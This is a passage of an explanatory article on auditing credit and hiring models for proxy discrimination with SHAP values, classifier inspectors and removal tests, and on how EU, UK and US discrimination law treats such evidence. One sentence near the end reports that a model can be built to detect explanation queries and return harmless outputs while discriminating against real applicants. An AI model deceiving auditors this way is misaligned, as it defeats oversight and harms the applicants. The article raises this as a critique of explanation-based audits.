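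The researchers tried these tests on an XGBoost model trained to imitate COMPAS, with race as an input. The global importance of race was 0.05, compared with 0.01 for a shuffled race column used as a benchmark. They also measured the Wasserstein distance between Black and white defendants' scores, which is the average distance that values in one distribution must move to match the other. Among people who did not reoffend, it was 0.100 for race and 0.012 for the shuffled column. Among those who did reoffend, it was 0.110 for race and 0.010 for the shuffled column.

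Unlike global importance, a comparison of SHAP distributions shows which group benefits. But with interventional SHAP, a model that never receives race passes all of these tests, however much it relies on postcodes. A better test of equality of opportunity would be to split the whole gap between groups by feature among people who did not reoffend, because this would include every input's contribution.

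### The Equal Treatment Inspector

Mougan and colleagues compare the SHAP values of all the features together, which can reveal differences that averages hide. Their Equal Treatment Inspector is a classifier that tries to predict people's group from their SHAP values:

1. Divide the data into three parts and train the model on the first. An auditor who already has a model can skip this step.
2. Calculate the SHAP values for everyone in the second part, leaving out the protected attribute's own column if there is one.
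3. Train the inspector to predict group membership from these values.
4. Apply the inspector to the third part and measure its AUC.

If the SHAP values are independent of group membership, every inspector has a true AUC of 0.5. The best possible prediction is then the group's share of the population, which is the same for everyone and so gives an AUC of 0.5. No inspector can do better than this. An AUC below 0.5 is also impossible, because reversing that inspector's predictions would give an AUC above 0.5.

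The measured AUC can differ slightly from 0.5 by chance, so Mougan and colleagues use the Brunner–Munzel test to check whether it is significantly higher. Unlike the more common Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, this test does not assume that the distribution of the inspector's scores has the same shape in both groups. With enough data, an auditor using a 5% significance level will reject equal treatment about 5% of the time when the model does treat the groups equally.

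The test has no similar limit on how often it misses unequal treatment. For one XGBoost model, an inspector using a single decision tree had an AUC of 0.634, while one using logistic regression had an AUC of 0.821. A low AUC may therefore just mean that the inspector is weak.

Mougan and colleagues applied the method to XGBoost models trained on 2014 ACS data from California, with logistic regressions as inspectors. For comparison, they trained a second inspector on the models' predictions alone. When they assigned people to groups at random, the AUC from the SHAP values was 0.501. The table gives some results for real groups, averaged over 100 random samples.

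| Prediction task | Groups compared | AUC from SHAP values | AUC from predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and Other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Employment | Other and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Moving house | Asian and Mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |
| Commuting time | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Commuting time | White and Mixed | 0.557 | 0.497 |

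For commuting time, the SHAP values for Asian and Black people were distributed differently, but the differences on individual features cancelled out, so the predictions for the two groups had almost the same distribution. An audit of outcomes alone would miss these differences, and so would global importance, because it doesn't compare groups.

A high AUC is less clear as evidence of discrimination, because the AUC doesn't depend on how strongly the model uses a proxy. In a linear model, a smaller coefficient shrinks all of an input's SHAP values in proportion, but an ideal classifier can predict just as well from them. We can illustrate this by adding to the earlier worked examples a model that barely uses the proxy, then calculating the best AUC an inspector could achieve.

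| Model | Group gap | Global importance of P (or of each proxy) | Best AUC from SHAP values | Best AUC from predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2P + S, where P is a proxy | 3.2 | 1.70 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 0.001P + S, where P is a proxy | 0.0016 | 0.0009 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 2P₁ + 2P₂ + S, where the proxies cancel | 0 | 1.70 | above 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2P + S, where P is unrelated to Z | 0 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

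*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* states that an inspector that beats random chance proves that the model treats groups differently. The second model does treat them differently, but the difference is too small for any applicant to notice. An auditor who finds a high AUC should therefore also split the gap by feature to see how large the effects are.

In practice, the inspector may be less sensitive to tiny effects than an ideal one. Logistic regression software usually penalises large coefficients, so it tends to ignore columns with very small values. This may have helped in a simulation by Mougan and colleagues, where one input correlated with the protected attribute but had no effect on the outcome. The inspector's AUC correctly stayed near 0.5, an advantage over a classifier trained on the raw inputs, which wrongly flagged the model.

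The inspector's coefficients suggest which features are responsible. In the income task, education stood out, while weekly hours mattered less. In the task about moving house, the main feature was ancestry, as expected given its close link to race. Education is a much more defensible input, but the inspector's AUC would be the same whether or not using education was justified.

### Whether recovering gender shows that a model uses it

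Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, also trained classifiers to recover a protected attribute, but from a model's inputs instead of its SHAP values. They used the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan to train 12 models that predict default without gender as an input. Half of the models received age, education and marital status, and the other half received only financial records.

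The models were 76% to 78% accurate, and men and women received favourable predictions at nearly the same rate. Even so, the separate classifiers could predict gender from the remaining inputs, with an AUC of up to 0.65. They did better with age and marital status than with financial records alone. Among the financial records, the credit limit and the latest bill were the most predictive of gender. Navya and colleagues conclude that the default models discriminate through these proxies.

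The experiment doesn't show this, because the gender classifiers never query the default models. Their AUC would still be 0.65 if the lender approved everyone. In Tschantz's terms, they measure the inputs' capacity to reveal gender, not whether the model uses that capacity. An AUC of 0.65 is also much lower than the 0.93 that Ceccon and colleagues reached for sex in the Adult data.

Navya and colleagues link the two by noting that the credit limit and the latest bill also have high SHAP scores in the default models. But a model can use a column for information other than gender, just as the imaginary bank's harmless rule uses postcode without using race. A more direct check would be to predict gender from the default models' output. The nearly equal approval rates suggest that these predictions wouldn't be very accurate, although equal rates can hide differences within each group.

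Comparing men's and women's SHAP values in the default models comes closer to showing whether the models use proxies for gender. Navya and colleagues found significant differences for age (t = −6.98), education (2.40) and marital status (−2.09). Global importance would not have revealed these differences, but t-statistics measure the strength of the evidence for a difference rather than its size. With 15,000 people in each group, a t-statistic of 7 corresponds to a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations.

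They interpret the differences as a sign that the model assesses men and women differently. But a model that doesn't receive gender applies the same formula to everyone, so the differences must arise because men and women have different ages, education and marital status, or different combinations of them. If the opposite signs mean that some features favour men and others favour women, the effects may partly cancel, as in the loan simulation. Splitting the gap by feature would show the size of each effect, but not whether age or a credit limit is a fair basis for predicting default.

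### How dropping race turns a postcode into a proxy

The Taiwan study asks whether proxies exist after a lender removes gender. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, examine how removing a protected attribute changes the way a model uses its proxies. In their example, clerks at a lender have set interest rates by the rule

rate = β₀ − x₁ − z

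Here β₀ is a base rate, x₁ is the applicant's relative salary, and z is race, which we code as 1 for white applicants and −1 for others. The clerks discriminate directly but ignore the zip code, x₂. Suppose zip code has a correlation of r with race, salary is unrelated to both, and each variable has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

A linear model trained on the clerks' decisions, with race among its inputs, learns their rule and gives zip code a weight of zero. If the lender drops race before training, the model instead learns

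rate = β₀ − x₁ − r x₂

The model now redlines, which the clerks did not do. If there are equal numbers of white and non-white applicants and r is 0.8, the gap between their average rates falls from 2 to 1.28, or 64% of its original size.

According to Grabowicz and colleagues, induced discrimination happens when the influence of a feature associated with the protected attribute changes as one decision process replaces another. An auditor can detect it by training the model with and without race and comparing the SHAP importance of each proxy. The importance of zip code in the model without race would not be enough evidence by itself, because zip code could have the same weight for a legitimate reason. Papanikou and colleagues compared income models with and without sex in this way.

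The proposed remedy is to train the model with race and remove race afterwards. For each applicant, the lender runs the full model with race values drawn from the whole population and averages the outputs. In the example, race then contributes the same amount to every applicant's result, and the weight on zip code stays at zero.

In simulations, dropping the protected attribute made a correlated input more influential as the correlation increased, while averaging kept its influence steady. Averaging also led to smaller group gaps than dropping. On the COMPAS, German credit and Adult data, averaging preserved the influence of the two inputs most correlated with the protected attribute. Most of the other fairness methods tested had smaller group gaps, but they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of at least one of these inputs. In one simulation, methods that enforced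 equal outcomes gave increasing weight to an irrelevant input because it correlated with the protected attribute.

Comparing a proxy's weight in models with and without race is very useful for explaining where that weight came from, but it takes the original decisions as the reference point. If the clerks who made those decisions had redlined by zip code and never considered race, zip code would have the same weight in both models. The auditor would find no induced discrimination, and averaging over race would leave the redlining in place.

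Grabowicz and colleagues treat such cases as indirect discrimination, which depends on whether the link between the feature and race is fair under the law. Salary raises the same problem. If employers pay non-white workers less for the same skills, the lender first has to correct the salary figures, which requires someone to decide that they need correcting.

### Explaining a single decision

A rejected applicant usually cares more about their own rejection than about a group average. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* uses logic to explain individual decisions. An explanation is a minimal set of a person's characteristics that guarantees the decision, so anyone who shares them gets the same result regardless of their other characteristics. To find one, a program removes the person's characteristics one at a time and restores any whose removal could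 change the decision.

The paper's example uses simplified German credit records with ten yes-or-no features. A neural network rates a man called Yahya as a good credit risk. The explanation for this rating consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his reason for borrowing (to buy a car) and his marital status (single). It doesn't mention gender, but the data contain no single women who borrowed to buy a car. The explanation therefore applies only to men, which makes it a factor of proxy discrimination.

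Global importance would miss this because it scores each feature separately, and marital status and the reason for borrowing reveal gender only in combination. But the rule is fragile, because one woman with a car loan and Yahya's other listed characteristics would be enough to clear this explanation. The calculation also becomes difficult with more features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, which an auditor could easily query, but the number doubles with each extra feature. The researchers instead used the network's weights, which are not available for a black-box model.

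They also prove that an audit's result can depend on inputs that describe no real person. If a proxy reveals gender perfectly among real people, a test that changes only the gender entry can flag one model and clear another, even though both models give the same output for every real person.

The paper calls Yahya's rating both biased and fair. The researchers match his explanation with one for women who have the same age, savings and loan length but are not single. These women also get a good rating. The verdict depends entirely on the assumption that the two descriptions represent equal creditworthiness, and the auditor has to supply that assumption.

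*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) uses a simpler test of individual decisions. Barach trained a logistic regression on the Adult data as a stand-in for hiring software, treating a predicted high income as a decision to advance the candidate. The model received sex, race and whether the person was 40 or over. The audit replaces these entries with those of a group Barach treats as privileged and scores the candidate again. The decision counts as changed if the two scores fall on different sides of the threshold.

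This happened in 8.0% of the 14,653 test cases. Barach then checked how well different signals could pick out the changed decisions:

| Signal | AUC for finding changed decisions |
|---|---|
| Size of the change in score | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected attributes' share of the total attribution | 0.265 |

The last row is the most important result. It shows the protected share, which is the sum of the absolute contributions of sex, race and age divided by the total for all features. This signal did worse than chance because it ignores the threshold, though it seems a natural measure of bias in a decision. A candidate with very weak qualifications may have a large protected share and still have no chance of advancing. The model advanced only 12.8% of candidates, so those close to the threshold probably had large contributions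 from education and hours, which made their protected share small.

The AUC of 0.963 is much less impressive, because the change in score is also part of the definition of a changed decision. An auditor who has both scores already knows which decisions changed and doesn't need a signal to find them. The same applies to Barach's finding that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes uncovers 55% of the harmed candidates, since the auditor could list all of them.

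Only 0.9% of candidates were harmed, meaning they would have advanced with the privileged group's entries. Most of the other changed decisions were probably due to age. The audit treats people aged 40 and over as disadvantaged because US law protects them, but in census data they often earn more than younger people.

The test shows which decisions depend on the protected entries, which global importance can't do. But it measures only direct influence, because it leaves the other columns unchanged. Reversing every decision that changed in the test raised women's rate of advancing from 8% to 45% of men's. Barach attributes the remaining difference to education, working hours and other features that correlate with the protected attributes. The audit had already classified these features as merit, so its results can't show whether that classification is right.

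## What readers and discrimination law can do with the scores

A high score for postcode or working hours suggests possible discrimination only if the reader knows that the input is a proxy for a protected characteristic. An auditor can check this against data. Loan officers and refused applicants can usually rely only on general knowledge, and a judge also needs to know which legal claim the score supports.

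### Whether people notice a proxy in an explanation

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, showed 350 people in the United States a model's predictions and asked them to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applicants came from about 14,000 real loans on the lending website Prosper. The researchers gave each applicant an invented gender and university. They assigned the genders so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time, and some of the universities were women's colleges.

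Some participants saw each applicant's gender and worked with a model that used it, while the others saw the university instead and worked with a model that used that. In both groups, some people also saw a chart of how far each feature had moved the prediction towards "complete" or "late". Both models were logistic regressions, and the charted scores were close to interventional SHAP values.

Participants judged ten applicants, rated the model's fairness, and then judged ten more. In each set of ten, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Between the sets, the researchers told all participants that the model had favoured men. They also told some of the people who saw universities which colleges were associated with women. The others learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, with postcode and race as the example. The six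 conditions were gender, university with the college information, and university without it, each with or without charts.

The table shows how charts and disclosures changed two measures: how fair participants thought the model was, and the rate at which they predicted on-time repayment for women divided by the rate for men. A higher ratio means more equal treatment. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

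| Change | Model uses | Perceived fairness of the model | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding charts | gender | −0.89* | −0.13* |
| Adding charts | university | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias, without charts | university | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing the bias and the colleges, without charts | university | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclosing the bias, with charts | university | −0.43* | +0.10* |
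| Disclosing the bias and the colleges, with charts | university | −0.66* | +0.16* |

The charts helped people notice bias when the model used gender, but not when it used university. In both cases the charts made decisions less equal, because participants accepted fewer women. Some people apparently took the chart as information about the applicant, writing, for example, that graduates of women's colleges had not gone to a good college. Participants with charts were also more accurate, but that is a poor argument for charts here. The researchers had built the bias against women into the outcomes, so agreeing with a biased model was often scored as correct.

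Disclosure helped most when people also had charts, but mainly by undoing the harm the charts had done. People who had charts and both disclosures did not make significantly more equal decisions than people who had neither charts nor disclosures.

It is less clear how much the information about colleges added. Among people with charts, it was associated with a further rise of 0.06 in the ratio, which is within the margin of error by a rough calculation. The effect on people's reasons was clearer. The share who said they had disagreed with the model because it was unfair rose by 22 percentage points with both disclosures and by 3 with the bias disclosure alone. Nobody judged the second set without any disclosure, so practice or having answered questions about fairness may explain some of the changes.

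Anyone who gives SHAP charts to a lender's staff should therefore list, next to the scores, the inputs that predict sex or race. Even then, some people will defer to the model. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

### Eight versions of SHAP in use

Goyal and colleagues tested one kind of score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, compared eight versions of SHAP that differ in how they fill in absent features. Thirty-seven people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets covering maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and usually a chart of the four largest SHAP values, with a short sentence about each. They then decided whether the case was risky and rated their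 confidence.

No version of SHAP made people measurably more accurate than they were without an explanation, but several made them more confident. Conditional SHAP raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, the largest increase of any version, while interventional SHAP raised them by 11%, which was not statistically significant. Small effects on accuracy are still possible. For interventional SHAP, the results are consistent with anything from a 47% fall in the odds of a correct decision to a 9% rise.

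The study also examined whether common benchmarks for explanations predict how useful people find the explanations. One benchmark removes features in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's prediction becomes uncertain. Another measures whether a few features receive most of the credit. None of the benchmarks was positively associated with how clear people found the explanations or how confident they felt, and people were less confident when a few features received most of the credit. A software vendor's high benchmark score is therefore little evidence that its charts will help people make decisions.

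Participants were not looking for discrimination, so the study can't show which version is best for finding proxies. But the result for conditional SHAP is a concern because readers may trust it too much, and the size of its score for a protected attribute is a poor guide to the size of the effect. A chart of four features also leaves out any proxy that ranks fifth or lower.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

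European Union and UK law distinguish direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A company can defend indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but there is generally no such defence for direct discrimination. For example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums, even though gender helps to predict claims.

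Direct discrimination does not require intent and can occur through a proxy. According to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), a UK lender therefore can't avoid liability just by removing the protected attribute from its model. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) uses Tschantz's distinction between capacity and use to explain what a claimant must prove. The proxy must have an "inextricable link" to the protected characteristic, and it must have significantly influenced the decision, though it need not be the main cause.

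UK courts require everyone whom the rule disadvantages to have the protected characteristic, but the rule need not disadvantage everyone who has it. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age did not, which met the requirement. Datta and colleagues' definition of a proxy is stricter in this respect, because it requires the proxy and the protected characteristic to predict each other.

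The Court of Justice has sometimes accepted a looser link. It found that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination because some religions require large signs, such as headscarves, even though the ban would also affect people wearing large political signs.

Even a perfect statistical match between a feature and a protected group may not be enough for a court to find them inextricably linked. Weerts and colleagues looked for proxies in the Adult data and concluded that "Husband" and "Wife" are almost certainly inextricably linked to sex, since a person of the other sex would have had the other label. All 23 people in the data whose native country is Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept this as an inextricable link, because there are so few of them and the Court of Justice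 has held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

The imaginary bank's redlining rule refuses only Black applicants, so it appears to meet the UK test for direct discrimination. In a real city, some white people would also live in the refused postcodes, and a UK court would then probably treat the rule as indirect discrimination, unless the bank had chosen those postcodes because of race.

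Combinations of inputs can also be inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. For example, if a school admitted only boys until a certain year, anyone who attended it and is over a certain age is male, though attendance alone doesn't reveal a person's sex. It is unclear how complicated a combination the courts would accept.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

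The closest US equivalents of direct and indirect discrimination are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is narrower than direct discrimination, because a claimant has to show intent or an explicit classification by a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues explain that most scholars have assumed a developer can avoid disparate treatment by leaving the protected characteristic out of the model, unless the developer deliberately chose inputs that would disadvantage a group.

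Disparate impact is similar to indirect discrimination. A claimant shows that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and the company can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The claimant may still win by showing that another practice would meet that need with less harm. US employment guidelines treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Goyal and colleagues used this threshold in their lending experiment, although the guidelines cover employment.

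Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give it low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to stop recognising disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. The Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

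On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and community group sued the CFPB over the change, which removed or narrowed three protections in its lending rules. Rouzer (2026) announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that another suit was already under way.

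Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims over employment and housing, even when federal agencies choose not to. The federal employment discrimination statute expressly allows these claims, and the Supreme Court accepted them for housing in 2015. States can also enforce their own laws. Credit claims are less secure because they have relied heavily on the CFPB's rules. For now, a gap between groups is more likely to matter in a private or state case than to a federal agency, which would look for disparate treatment.

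### What each kind of evidence can help to show

An importance score, a removal test and a group gap support different parts of a legal claim.

| Claim | Importance scores | Removal test | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination because the model uses the protected attribute | A nonzero interventional SHAP value shows that the model uses it | Cannot separate this use from the effect of proxies | Does not show the reason for the difference |
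| Direct discrimination through a proxy (EU and UK) | Can show that the proxy influenced the decision, but not that its link to the attribute is inextricable | Shows that information about the attribute affects decisions, but not through which proxy | Does not show which proxy the model used |
| Indirect discrimination or disparate impact | Splitting the gap by feature shows which inputs contribute to it | Can reveal an effect of proxies that the average gap hides | Usually the main evidence that a group is worse off |
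| Disparate treatment (US) | Can show explicit use of the attribute, but not why a developer chose a proxy | Does not show intent | May support other evidence of intent, but is rarely enough by itself |

None of the three can justify a decision rule, but they can help a court compare alternatives. If splitting the gap by input shows that most of it comes from one input, the claimant can ask the lender to retrain the model without that input and measure how much accuracy it loses. Retraining is necessary because the model may use other columns in place of the missing input. A small loss of accuracy and a much smaller gap would be good evidence that a less harmful practice was available.

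### Whether explanations can prove or rule out discrimination

Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, argue that explanations of black-box models are useful but cannot be the only safeguard against discrimination. They ask whether such explanations can establish a prima facie case in EU law, meaning enough evidence to make the defendant answer the claim. In a summary with the same title, El-Sharif (2022) says explanations fall short mainly because they aren't designed to show whether groups receive equal outcomes, and because they are approximations that can be unstable or inaccurate, so they can't reliably show that discrimination is absent.

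Even an exact score of zero for race does not show that a model is free of discrimination, because a model that redlines can produce that score. Developers can also manipulate the scores. SHAP and LIME query a model with artificial records, so a developer can build a model that detects those records and returns harmless outputs for them while discriminating against real applicants. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) cite demonstrations of this deception and conclude that no explanation method applied after training can certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

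The case against using explanations to establish discrimination is weaker. El-Sharif's description of these methods as building a simpler model that imitates the black box fits LIME but not interventional SHAP, which averages the black box's own outputs. SHAP's sampling errors can be large, as the stability experiments showed, but an auditor can measure and reduce them. SHAP values can also address unequal outcomes directly, by dividing the gap between groups among the features.

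A claimant doesn't need a guarantee that the scores are accurate. A prima facie case only has to be strong enough to shift the burden of proof to the company, which can then produce better evidence from its own model. For direct discrimination through a proxy, something like an importance score may be necessary. Weerts and colleagues point out that comparing outcomes between groups is not enough for such a claim, because the court also has to know that the model used the proxy. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh) also treats explanations as a starting point for legal claims.

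This reply supports using scores to start a case, but it doesn't make them a good defence. A court should give much more weight to a claimant's evidence that a proxy strongly influenced a decision than to a company's evidence that sex has a low score.

It also assumes that the claimant can get the scores. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* notes that indirect discrimination can remain hidden, which makes a prima facie case hard to build. *Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act* (Grozdanovski, 2025) examines how EU law might give people information about an algorithm before a trial. One possible route was a proposed directive on liability for AI, but the European Commission has withdrawn it.

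### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his limit was 10 times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and set the limits, replied that it did not know applicants' sex when it made its decisions.

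The New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed the bank's records and policies, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. In March 2021, the department reported that it had found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact. Men and women with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar outcomes. The department explained that spouses who share their finances can still have very different credit records, for instance if one is only an authorised user of the other's card. But it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

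The bank's reply does not answer a complaint about proxies. Even if the reply was true, a score of zero for sex from interventional SHAP or a single-feature test would have added nothing to it.

SHAP could have been more useful for explaining why two spouses got different results. Subtracting one spouse's SHAP values from the other's divides the difference in the model's output among its inputs. A couple could have seen how much of the difference came from, say, the length of each person's credit history, the kind of explanation they had been unable to get. The comparison would not have shown whether women in general were worse off.

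Comparing men and women with similar credit characteristics is a sensible way to check whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, but it can miss proxies. In the worked model f = 2P + S, the gap between the groups is 3.2, but an auditor who compares people with the same P and S will find no difference, because the model gives them identical scores. If the department's analysis held constant the credit characteristics that the bank's model used, it would have found little difference between men and women even if some of those characteristics were proxies for sex.

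The average difference in credit limits between all men and all women would have included any effect of proxies, along with real differences in credit risk. Splitting that difference by feature could have shown whether, for example, short credit histories accounted for much of it. US lenders generally can't ask for applicants' sex outside mortgage lending, so an auditor usually has to infer it, often from first names. Wrong guesses tend to make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

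A removal test could have estimated how many credit limits depended on information about sex anywhere in the credit records. If it had shown that many did, mainly because women more often had short credit histories of their own, the department would still have had to decide whether the bank needed to use that information. It could have asked the bank to test a model that gave more weight to a spouse's good record when scoring authorised users, and to report how far the gap narrowed and how many more borrowers defaulted.
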